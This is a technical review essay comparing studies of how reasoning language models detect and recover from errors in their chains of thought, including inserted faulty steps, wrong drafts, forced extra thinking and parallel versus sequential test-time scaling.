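In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can find the faulty step itself. They had eight open-weight models write one observation, calculation or deduction at a time, with a marker after each. If the final answer didn't match the answer key, the model was told that it was wrong, but not where the error was. The model then read its numbered steps and named the one it judged to be the first faulty step. A program deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from the remaining steps. For comparison, the researchers also had the models write ordinary chains of thought and quote the faulty passage.

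To judge the results, they asked three other models to find the first error and used the earliest candidate when the three disagreed. By this standard, the tested models removed the first error in 60% to 80% of cases when they had written in separate steps, but in only 30% to 45% with ordinary chains, where they tended to pick a passage after the first error. The standard is rough because the three judges named the same step only 51% of the time and were within one step of each other 74% of the time.

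In one of their examples, a model had to work out the speed at which two thirds of the particles in a beam would survive the trip to a detector, given the speed at which one third survive. It set up an inequality the wrong way round in step 6 but identified step 10, where it chose its answer, as the mistake. It continued from step 9, with the error in step 6 still in place, and reached the same wrong answer. It then identified step 6 as the mistake, continued from step 5 with the correct decay law, and solved the problem. Across all the experiments, continuations succeeded about five percentage points more often when the first error had been removed. Some of this difference may arise because errors are easier to find in easier problems.

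With the answer key, the method scored 20 to 40 points higher than ordinary chains, but much of that gain did not come from correction. GPT-OSS-120B solved 24% of the AIME problems with ordinary chains and 65% when it wrote step by step, before it had corrected anything. Correction raised this only to 70%. The ordinary chains were limited to 2,048 tokens, while the step-by-step version could run to 100 steps, so the extra length is a likely reason for the difference between the two. On multiple-choice questions, the answer key also lets a model gain points by guessing, as it did in the early self-correction experiments. The smallest Llama model went from 22% to 63% on GPQA this way.

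The hardest problems in the MATH collection are a better guide because they have no answer options to guess from. On these problems, correction added 15 to 25 points to the step-by-step scores. Samanta and colleagues did not compare this gain with the gain from an equal number of attempts started from scratch and checked against the same answer key, and they acknowledge that the method may work through resampling rather than genuine correction.

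The experiment also does not show whether knowing about an error protects a model from it. The program removes the steps the model judged to be wrong, and the prompt for the next attempt contains only the remaining steps, without that judgment. If the real error is in the remaining steps, the prompt contains no warning about it.

Without the answer key, detecting wrong answers became the weak point. A single check by the model caught 68.3% of wrong answers but also flagged about a third of the right ones. On AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B's step-by-step accuracy fell from 61% to 30% when it decided for itself what to correct. Its accuracy rose to 63% when the program restored the first answer if the model called its answer wrong but could find no faulty step, or if it ran out of attempts.

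### When the model rejects the draft itself

A model that finds a flaw in a draft has more information than one that has only read a label saying the draft is wrong. Cheng and colleagues therefore went back to their original runs with one unlabelled wrong draft and kept only those in which the model had declared the draft incorrect. The accuracy in these runs estimates *a* in the formula above. Each pair in the table compares the clean-start score with the score in these runs on the same problems.

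| Model | Competition mathematics (average of four sets) | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1 → 81.5 | 66.5 → 66.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | 62.3 → 71.4 | 50.8 → 56.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.5 → 50.4 | 55.3 → 43.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.6 → 45.2 | 44.5 → 32.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.6 → 60.4 | 57.9 → 48.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.3 → 30.5 | 44.8 → 25.0 |

The Nemotron models recovered completely or did better than from a clean start. GPT-OSS-20B still scored about 20 points below its clean start on both kinds of problem, but it recovered fully on MMLU-Redux and the Game of 24.

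Cheng and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the models because it keeps the runs that were already going well. A model often checks a draft by working out the answer itself. If it gets the right answer, it rejects the draft because the two answers differ. If it makes the same mistake as the draft, it approves the draft, and the analysis excludes that run.

Suppose a model ignores the draft while solving the problem and is right in 60 of 100 runs. In 20 of the others, it happens to reach the draft's wrong answer and therefore calls the draft correct. Excluding those 20 runs makes accuracy appear to rise from 60% to 75% (60 of 80), although the draft had no effect. This kind of selection could easily produce the Nemotron models' gains of five and nine points in mathematics, so those gains are not good evidence that a model benefits from seeing a failed attempt. A fairer baseline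 would also exclude clean starts whose answers match the draft's.

The losses are more convincing because they appear despite the selection. In mathematics, the wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by about 33 points overall and by about 20 points in the runs where the model had rejected the draft. So 60% of the loss remained after rejection, and the true share is probably higher. On GPQA-Diamond, 40% to 66% of the loss remained for the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models, and almost none for Nemotron-32B. Losses after rejection are more surprising on a multiple-choice test, where rejecting an option should make the question easier.

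GPT-OSS-20B also does badly when it has to act on an error. *SecondChance* (2026) tested how well AI agents recover from errors, partly in simulated phone-service tasks. In runs where the models had a plan, GPT-OSS-20B told the user about the error 61% of the time but never corrected it. Qwen3-4B acknowledged the error in 67% of runs and corrected it in 17%. Repairing a customer's account takes different skills from solving a maths problem, but in both settings, a model's acknowledgement of an error is poor evidence that it will correct it.

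Cheng and colleagues' two experiments give different estimates of how much harm remains after a model notices that a draft is wrong. In mathematics, the Nemotron and Qwen3 models still had about half their loss when the draft was labeled wrong, and little or none when they had rejected it themselves. The second estimate is too low because of the selection. The first may be too high, because a model can read the label without finding the mistake, and then repeat it. For these models, failure to notice therefore explains at least about half of the loss in mathematics. For GPT-OSS-20B, most of the loss remains after noticing, but the instruction to inspect the draft causes some of it. Cheng and colleagues ran neither analysis on GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, whose losses were so small that separating the causes would require many more problems.

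## When do reasoning models recover from wrong steps?

Most of the experiments so far give a model a whole failed attempt or the beginning of one. Other researchers have inserted a single mistake into reasoning that was correct up to that point. Reasoning models usually recover from this, including some that do badly after a wrong beginning.

### One bad step in correct reasoning

The largest experiment of this kind is by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They chose nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, five of them from DeepSeek's distilled series. The problems were 600 from mathematics olympiads, 231 science questions and 326 logic puzzles, and every model had solved all of them. The researchers stopped each model's own correct chain of thought 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way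 through and interfered with it in one of seven ways:

- Harmless changes: another model wrote the next step correctly, or rewrote everything so far in different words.
- Noise: random characters made the latest step unreadable, or a paragraph from Wikipedia replaced it.
- Misleading text: another model added a faulty step or an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain of thought on an unrelated topic replaced the latest step.

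The original model then wrote eight continuations of the altered text. It counted as having recovered if at least five reached the right answer.

By this measure, recovery was nearly perfect in most cases and similar for all seven kinds of interference. Paraphrasing the reasoning, which introduces no error, caused the most consistent drop. Early interference lowered recovery more than late interference did, and the smallest model always did worst. In one test with the cut at 30%, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered in 65.3% of cases, its 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 94.0%, and QwQ-32B in 99.3%. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B recovered in more than 99% of cases even after up to five faulty steps with their own reasoning in between.

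The five-out-of-eight rule hides moderate losses. If interference lowered a model's chance of success from 100% to 80% on every problem, the model would still count as recovered about 94% of the time. Von Recum and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they required all eight continuations to be right, so the losses were probably not that large.

Recovery is also easy after late cuts, because reasoning models write much of their text after a first candidate answer. A correct chain cut at 90% of its length will usually contain the right answer already, so the model only has to repeat it. This may be the main reason late interference did so little damage.

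Some of the supposedly faulty steps may have been correct. In the paper's example, writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number makes it 12 less than nine times the original. The "faulty" step sets 500 plus the original number equal to 12 less than nine times the original, which is correct. The invented facts are a better test because the paper's example of one is plainly false. The models recovered from such facts about as well as from the supposedly faulty steps.

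### Doubt and its cost

After the interference, the models often wrote something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Von Recum and colleagues measured this by having a language model judge whether each of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt. In undisturbed chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply right after the interference, especially after noise or misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in chains that later reached the right answer.

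Rewriting the reasoning had the opposite effect. Only 6.8% of the rewritten sentences expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same assured style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their own sentences. When the rewriting came at the 10% point, four of five models wrote chains about 60% shorter than before. The researchers conclude that doubt helps models recover, but the rewriting experiment alone can't establish this because the models also reasoned much less afterwards.

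Adding the word "Wait" after the interference is a more direct test. On the logic puzzles, it raised recovery from faulty steps and invented facts by at most about one percentage point, but there was little room for improvement. When an unrelated chain of thought had begun at the 10% point, "Wait" raised recovery by 20.5 points, so without it the models recovered in at most 79.5% of these cases. A prompt to reconsider seems to matter most when the model has drifted to another topic and has to notice it. Yang and colleagues found the same difficulty with irrelevant reasoning.

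Recovery also takes extra tokens. In eight of the nine models, a faulty step made the chain 9% to 32% longer on average, and a paragraph from Wikipedia made it 53% to 665% longer. A correct step written by another model also changed the length, by between −0.3% and +14%. Subtracting this change from the increase after a faulty step leaves 3 to 18 percentage points for the error itself. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote chains about five times as long after either a faulty or a correct step, so the error can't be the reason.

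### Models with and without reasoning training

All nine of these models had been trained to reason at length. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested five models without such training alongside R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then inserted an error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division, and the original model continued. In a second version of the experiment, all seven models continued from the same altered openings, which another model had written.

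The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | GSM8K: no error | Error in own opening | Error in another model's opening | MATH-500: no error | Error in own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
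| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
| R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

R1 recovered from nearly all the inserted errors on these two tests. On a set of GSM8K problems with changed names and numbers, however, its score fell from 98.4% to 80.0% when the opening of its own reasoning contained an error.

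On GSM8K, QwQ scored 66.4% after an error in its own opening but only 24.0% after one in another model's. Silver and colleagues read its answers and concluded that QwQ begins its usual self-checking only when the opening resembles its own writing. Together with the effect of rewriting, this suggests that some models' ability to recover depends on the hesitant style they learned in training, and that they can lose this ability when the preceding text sounds confident.

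R1's score may be too high for a technical reason. The researchers ran the models through outside providers and could not guarantee that every provider made the model continue from the altered text. If a provider ignored that text, the model would seem to recover perfectly. R1's losses on the changed problems suggest that this did not happen in every case.

Newer models also do well on easy problems. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) asked 13 models to finish altered partial solutions to GSM8K problems, using 100 problems for each of five kinds of alteration. A false calculation such as 9 × 4 = 15 lowered Ministral 3B's accuracy from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B's from 95% to 39%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 98% to 73%, GPT-5.2 from 99% to 92%, and DeepSeek V3.2 from 98% to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each solved one more problem with the error than without it. A sample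 of 100 problems is too small to rank the stronger models by such small differences.

A false calculation lowered scores by an average of 18 points. Missing steps, irrelevant remarks and a false claim about what the problem's author thinks each lowered them by less than 3. The fifth alteration, a change of units, lowered them by about 9, but many of the questions did not specify a unit, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been right.

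The models also differed in how they handled an incorrect calculation. GPT-4o-mini used 42 + 14 = 54 without comment and got the wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash labeled a similar error a typo and corrected it. Mistral Large recalculated everything correctly without identifying the mistake.

### Taking over from a weaker model

The inserted errors interrupt solutions that would otherwise have been right. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) instead used reasoning that had not led to a right answer. They cut chains of thought by Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models at several points and kept the partial chains after which the model would have answered wrongly if forced to stop there. They then gave these partial chains to another model, usually a stronger one, as the start of its own reasoning. That model either had to answer at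 once or could reason further.

The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question. Each cell gives the range, in percent, across pairs of models.

| Test and share of the chain supplied | Right, answering at once | Right, after more reasoning | Same wrong answer, at once | Same wrong answer, after more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
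| GPQA-Diamond, 20% | 21–34 | 43–68 | 28–51 | 15–33 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 80% | 16–25 | 26–50 | 50–66 | 30–57 |
| MMLU-Pro, 20% | 14–30 | 46–69 | 28–42 | 14–24 |
| MMLU-Pro, 80% | 9–24 | 21–45 | 57–75 | 40–60 |

Further reasoning helped a great deal, but after most of a chain that pointed to a wrong answer, the second model still repeated that answer in 40% to 60% of cases on MMLU-Pro. If the model were equally likely to pick each wrong option, only about one in nine of its wrong answers would match by chance.

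The contrast between short and long openings is harder to interpret. A chain cut at 20% may contain no mistake and just not have reached the answer yet. Questions that the first model still gets wrong at 80% are harder on average, so the second model would do worse on them anyway. Running the second model from scratch on the same questions would show how much of the loss the partial chain caused.

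Length alone probably did not cause it. When Ballon and colleagues replaced a model's own chain with random tokens of the same length, the accuracy of its immediate answers ranged from 3.9 points below to 4.2 points above its accuracy with no reasoning. Replacing the chain with reasoning about a different question lowered accuracy by as much as 18.4 points.

In the experiment by von Recum and colleagues, QwQ-32B also took over chains begun by the 1.5-billion-parameter model. After interference at the 30% point, it recovered in 97.1% of cases. Those chains had been on course for a right answer to a problem that both models could solve. A strong model evidently has little trouble continuing a weaker model's reasoning, but it has much more trouble when that reasoning has gone wrong on a hard question.

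### Wrong answers in earlier turns

A model's earlier wrong answers in a conversation can also influence its later answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a task in which the model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the total is 12 and the next word stands for −30, the model should reply −18.

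Almost all the models could do a single turn nearly perfectly, but they made more errors as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with replies that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The fall in accuracy then has two parts:

A₁ − A₁₀₀(e) = [A₁ − A₁₀₀(0)] + [A₁₀₀(0) − A₁₀₀(e)]

A₁ is accuracy in turn 1, and A₁₀₀(e) is accuracy in turn 100 when a share *e* of the earlier replies is wrong. The first bracket is the loss from a long history without errors. The second is the additional loss from the errors, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

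Models that answered without thinking became less accurate as the history grew longer and as more of it was wrong. Larger models handled long histories better, and very large ones such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But even their accuracy fell as the share of errors grew, an effect called self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models used their thinking mode. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for a correct result instead of the most likely continuation of the text. The software also removes the thinking from earlier turns, which may reduce their influence by making the model think about each new turn independently.

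The experiment does not separate these explanations. The second has some support, because models without thinking also did better when the researchers removed older turns from the context. But the result provides little evidence about failed branches, because the context contained a series of wrong totals without the reasoning that had produced them. A failed branch stays in the chain of thought in full while the model continues.

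The thinking models may not even have used the wrong totals. Sinha and colleagues found that the chains did not refer back to earlier answers, which suggests that the models added up all the numbers again from the user's messages in every turn. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of accuracy, which counts a turn as correct if the model updates the previous total correctly, even when that total is wrong. By that rule, a correct total after a wrong one would count as an error, so the researchers presumably scored these answers against the correct total.

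Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records with its thinking mode off. Without interference, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps on either of two computers. Serval then raised one number in the history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the false number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true number came before every message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

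The model kept an old error instead of making new ones, so this is not quite self-conditioning. Putting irrelevant text before every message also led to numbering errors in all 20 runs, so errors in the history are not the only cause. Serval did not test the thinking mode, so it remains open whether removing earlier thoughts is what protects that mode.

### Going back to a rejected idea

In the puzzles that Li and colleagues studied, rejected reasoning stays in the context, and 56% of Qwen3-8B's chains contained at least one step derived from a hypothesis that the model had already rejected. Such a return typically came 12 steps after the rejection in the logic grids and 79 steps after it in the Game of 24. Most returns (84% in the logic grids and 96.5% in the Game of 24) were silent, meaning that the chain didn't mention reopening the idea. In most cases the rejection had been right, so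 the model was returning to a hypothesis that could not work.

These returns seldom affected the answer. When the rejection was correct, the result of the return became part of the reasoning behind the final answer in 1.1% of cases in the logic grids and 0.5% in the Game of 24, but 14.9% in the planning tasks.

Overall, there is no clear link between returning to rejected ideas and ending with a wrong answer. Chains that returned to a rejected idea had lower odds of a wrong ending (odds ratio 0.66), but this result is not robust. Of the three kinds of puzzle, only the planning tasks show a significant link on their own, and there the researchers used a narrower definition of a return. When they compared chains for the same problem, the odds ratio was 0.90, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.14. When they used the number of returns per 100 steps instead of whether there were any, it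 was 1.19, so frequent returns went with more wrong answers.

For unsupported steps, meaning those that the established results did not permit, the odds ratio instead rose from 2.90 to 4.57 when Li and colleagues compared chains for the same problem. In the Game of 24, 65% of wrong answers depended on such a step, compared with 1% of right answers. The model never checked between 40% and 59% of these steps, depending on the puzzle. The first later check caught only 5% in the logic grids, 24% in the Game of 24 and 31% in the planning tasks. In these puzzles, then, Qwen3-8B's failure to reject wrong steps is a bigger problem than its return to ideas it has already rejected.

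### Why the results differ

The studies differ in how much wrong text they leave in the context, where it comes from and how hard the problems are:

| Study | Wrong text in the context | Source of the error | Problems | Result for reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Recum and colleagues | One altered step in correct reasoning | Inserted | Solved by all nine models | Nearly full recovery in most cases |
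| Silver and colleagues | One error in the first 100 tokens | Inserted | School and competition maths | R1 loses 2 to 22 points, QwQ 24 to 71 |
| Sinha and colleagues | Wrong answers from earlier turns | Inserted | Simple addition | No loss for Qwen3 |
| Sun and colleagues | First 15% of a wrong answer | The model's own | AIME and GPQA-Diamond | Loss of up to 27.5 points |
| Feng and colleagues | One failed branch | The model's own | Competition maths | 8 to 14 points better without it |
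| Ballon and colleagues | 20% to 80% of a chain with a wrong answer | Another, usually weaker model | GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro | 21% to 69% right after more reasoning |
| Cheng and colleagues | One whole wrong solution | Usually other models | Medium difficulty, mostly maths and science | From no loss to 38 points |

Differences in ability between the models cannot explain all of this, because DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-14B recovered from almost every altered step but lost 27.5 points after a wrong beginning. One difference between the two experiments is how much correct reasoning the model has available. A model can check a single false statement against the several correct steps before it, but if the whole attempt rests on a misreading, every step may be consistent with the mistake.

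A model can also tell more easily which of two conflicting results is wrong when the problem is easy for it. If it would solve the problem 95% of the time, a second calculation is very likely to be right and will expose the error. On a problem it solves only 30% of the time, the second calculation is usually wrong too. But recovery isn't always worse on harder problems. After an error in its own opening, Llama 3.3 70B kept 70% of its usual score on the harder MATH-500 but only 45% on GSM8K. One likely reason is that the 100-token opening makes up much of a short GSM8K solution, so the model has little left to work out independently.

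Models probably notice inserted errors more easily than their own, as Tsui's results suggest and Silver and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Qwen3-8B's checks missed most of its own unsupported steps. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of error at the same point in the same chain, which would show how much of the difference depends on whether the model made the error itself.

Recovery may depend more on the balance between correct and wrong reasoning in the chain than on the position of the error. This would explain why early interference did the most damage to correct chains, while a second model recovered less often from a long wrong chain than from a short one. The interference added the same amount of wrong text at every point, but a later cut left more correct reasoning before it. In the wrong chains, a later cut left more reasoning that led to the wrong answer.

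Larger models are much better at dealing with a false calculation, but training also matters. QwQ-32B-Preview recovered more often from errors at the start of its own output than Qwen2.5 72B, which is more than twice as large. Greater size did not prevent self-conditioning in models without thinking, and in experiments by Yang and colleagues, a short piece of irrelevant reasoning misled larger models more easily than smaller ones.

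## Does longer thinking make up for early mistakes?

A reasoning model that can recover from wrong steps should benefit from thinking for longer, because it has more chances to notice a mistake. Using more computation to answer a question is called test-time scaling, and it has two basic forms. Sequential scaling lengthens one chain of thought or revises a finished answer. The earlier text normally stays in the context, so an early mistake can influence everything after it. Parallel scaling makes several attempts from scratch and chooses among their answers by a vote, a test or a judge. An early mistake then affects only one attempt, but no attempt can build on what another has found.

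### Forcing a model to keep thinking

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a simple recipe for sequential scaling in *s1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training, on 1,000 questions with chains of thought from a Gemini model. A program controlled how long the resulting model, s1-32B, could think. It inserted an end-of-thinking marker to shorten a chain, or blocked that marker and added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to end its thinking. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to finish, but after "Wait" is added, it recounts and finds three.

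Making s1-32B think longer raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 correct answers out of 30. The gain levelled off after "Wait" had been inserted about six times, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Inserting "Wait" twice led to one more correct answer, while inserting "Hmm" or "Alternatively" twice led to none.

The s1 paper is known for a graph in which accuracy climbs steadily with thinking time. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, traced most of that climb to token limits that cut the model's reasoning short. A limit of 500 tokens makes the model answer before it has finished, and raising the limit only restores the lost accuracy. Models not trained on long chains of thought produced the same kind of curve. When "Wait" was added to make s1-32B continue past the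 point where it would have stopped, accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. On one pair of problems, the model solved only the first after one "Wait" and only the second after two.

Wu also added "Wait" to finished answers by four other models. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B scored 77.8% on AIME 2024 before the first "Wait", and its score was the same after the first and second. It kept the same answer about 98% of the time, and after the second "Wait" it repeated the previous text word for word more than half the time. More random sampling hardly changed how often this model kept its answer, and it lowered the accuracy of the other three.

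In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) removed the final answers from solutions to 90 AIME problems and made five models continue for 40 more steps, each starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively". The accuracy of QwQ and the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model fell steadily. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models and LIMO, another open reasoning model, improved at first and then fluctuated, without further gains after about ten steps. Fewer than 10% of revisions turned a wrong answer into a right one.

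The 32-billion-parameter distilled model kept its original wrong answer in 72% of cases, the 1.5-billion-parameter one in 58%, and QwQ in only 32%. QwQ's more frequent changes didn't help, because most of its new answers were wrong too.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Thinking More always Help?* that accuracy rose and then fell as three small distilled models thought for longer on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The 1.5-billion-parameter model normally used 385 thinking tokens per GSM8K problem and got 82.2% right. Repeatedly adding "Wait" to extend its thinking raised accuracy to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, then lowered it to 70.3% at about 16,000.

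They explain the pattern by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified picture, answers are points on a line, and an answer earns more the closer it is to the right one:

expected reward = exp(−d² / 2s) / √(2πs)

Here *d* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and *s* is the variance of the answers plus a constant that reflects how quickly the reward falls with distance. The reward is highest when s = d². If a model's answers cluster around a wrong value, spreading them out can raise the reward until s reaches d². If they already centre on the right answer, any added spread lowers the reward. The model's answers did spread out on GSM8K, where their entropy, a measure of unpredictability, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 by about 6,100 tokens. With natural logarithms, 2.79 corresponds to about 16 equally likely answers.

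The early gain from 82.2% to 87.3% correct is an improvement however the model achieves it, so Ghosal and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is an illusion. They also measured the spread without changing it, so the spread could result from reasoning that had already failed for another reason.

Wu's 32-billion-parameter model repeated itself, while the small model gave varying answers. Model size may explain part of this difference, and so may the amount of extra text, since Wu added "Wait" only twice. Neither behaviour corrects a wrong answer very often.

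All these experiments add "Wait" when a model is about to stop. By then it has usually written down an answer, which reasoning models rarely abandon on hard problems. Forced thinking therefore tests recovery at an unfavourable moment and shows little about mistakes that a model drops midway through its reasoning. Training for efficiency has not made the trick more effective either. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested it on a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with reinforcement learning under a fixed token limit. The model used more tokens, but the extra thinking did not improve its results as it had before that training.

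### Length that the model chooses

Wu distinguishes s1's curve from the growth of R1-Zero's chains during reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero learned for itself when more text was worth writing.

Even so, when a model answers the same question repeatedly, its longer chains are usually less accurate. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four open-weight models answer each question 20 times. They compared the answer with the shortest chain, the answer with the longest chain and a randomly chosen answer. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

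| Model | Shortest chain (% right) | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| R1-0528 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

The shortest chain's advantage is less consistent than it looks from these averages. R1-0528's gain over a random chain comes entirely from HMMT, where the shortest chain scored 83.3% and a random chain scored 68.2%. Each competition also has only 30 problems. The longest chains did clearly worse for every model.

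Length also depends on difficulty, so this correlation between length and accuracy, like others, does not show that stopping a long chain earlier would have made its answer correct. R1-0528 used about 13,000 tokens on the easiest third of the maths problems. On the hardest third, it used 23,000 when it succeeded and 32,000 when it failed. Its wrong chains contained an average of 323 words such as "wait" and "but", compared with 188 in its correct ones. Hard problems need long thinking, but many long chains are unsuccessful attempts to recover from a mistake.

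Hassid and colleagues turned this into a method. They start several attempts at once, stop the rest once the first three finish thinking, and take a vote among those three. In effect, they drop slow attempts instead of waiting for them to recover. This beat an ordinary majority vote at every budget they tested and was up to a third faster.

Models sometimes need longer thinking to recover from early mistakes. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without thinking on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, allowing both versions the same number of tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the thinking versions did better, and they often found the right solution only after exploring many wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles every model failed. In failed attempts, the thinking versions often settled on an early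 wrong answer and used their remaining tokens on it.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that some puzzles had no solution and that reaching the output limit could look like a failure of reasoning. These objections weaken the original paper's conclusions about the hardest puzzles, but they do not affect the successes at medium difficulty, which are good evidence that a long chain of thought can overcome a bad start.

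How often longer thinking makes up for early mistakes depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on some tasks. On one of these tasks, a set of visual puzzles, they still recovered only 23% of the time. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the ordinary models recovered more often.

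Newer models also show mixed results. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests judgment at turning points in automated research projects. Raising the thinking effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved four models' scores but lowered another's, Sol's, from 36.1% to 29.2%. Models also reviewed their medium-effort answers twice without being told whether those answers were right. One model, Terra, rose from 29.2% to 52.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.7% after the second. In one case, another model, Opus, chose the wrong plan, corrected itself in the first review, and returned to its original choice in the second, citing a reason that the project's code contradicted.

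### A second attempt, with or without the first

A small calculation shows what is at stake in the choice between continuing and starting over. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p*, and a retry that sees the failed attempt succeeds with probability *q*. A perfect checker picks out any right answer. Then

success with two clean starts = 1 − (1 − p)²

success with a clean start and, if it fails, a retry that sees the failure = p + (1 − p)q

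GPT-OSS-20B scores 0.586 on HMMT 2025 from a clean start (*p*) and 0.205 after a wrong draft (*q*). At these rates, at least one of two clean starts succeeds 83% of the time. If the model instead sees its failed first attempt before retrying, the success rate over both attempts is 67%. Seeing the failure helps only if *q* is greater than *p*.

This makes clean retries look better than they are, because a first failure is also a sign that the problem is hard. When *p* is an average over problems of different difficulty, the first formula becomes

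success with two clean starts = 1 − (1 − p)² − Var

where Var is the variance of the model's chance of success from one problem to another. For GPT-OSS-20B, the effect is large. If every problem had the same difficulty, five clean attempts would solve 98.8% of them at least once, but the actual figure was 86.0%. A smooth (beta) distribution of difficulty that fits both the 58.6% and the 86.0% puts two clean starts at about 73%. On that estimate, a clean retry after a failure succeeds about 35% of the time.

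The 67% is too high for the same reason, since the 20.5% comes from all the problems in the set, not just those the model had failed. GPT-OSS-20B is also an extreme case. A wrong draft hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro, so for a model like that the two schemes would be about equal.

*ReAPO* (2026) reports an experiment close to this calculation, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base on AIME 2025. One scheme sampled independent first attempts. The other sampled half as many and followed each failure with a retry that had the failed attempt in its context. Independent attempts did slightly better when there were only a few, but retries did better at large numbers. They matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts with about 1.7 times fewer responses.

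The second result is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random 2,048 times would find the right answer at least once on 87% of problems. With that many attempts, seeing a failure may help partly because the model avoids repeating the same guess. But the result still shows that a failed attempt can lead a model to try something new as well as draw it back to the same approach.

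### Comparisons at similar cost

Outside of tests and puzzles, a perfect checker is rarely available. Without one, choosing among parallel attempts requires another method, such as a majority vote, which needs at least three attempts to improve on a single attempt.

Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that sequential scaling works better than parallel scaling. Their main comparison doesn't support this, because they used the fine-tuned model for sequential scaling but voted among answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model before fine-tuning, for parallel scaling. The difference in results therefore includes the effect of training on long chains.

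Ghosal and colleagues used the same model to compare a vote among separate attempts with a single chain lengthened by adding "Wait". With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, the vote got about 92% right and the single chain 70%. That many tokens is enough for some 40 chains of normal length, so the comparison put the single chain at a severe disadvantage. Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern on harder problems. For an equal number of tokens, separate attempts by QwQ and the distilled Qwen-32B were more likely to include a right answer than a series of revisions, even when a right answer at any stage of the revisions counted.

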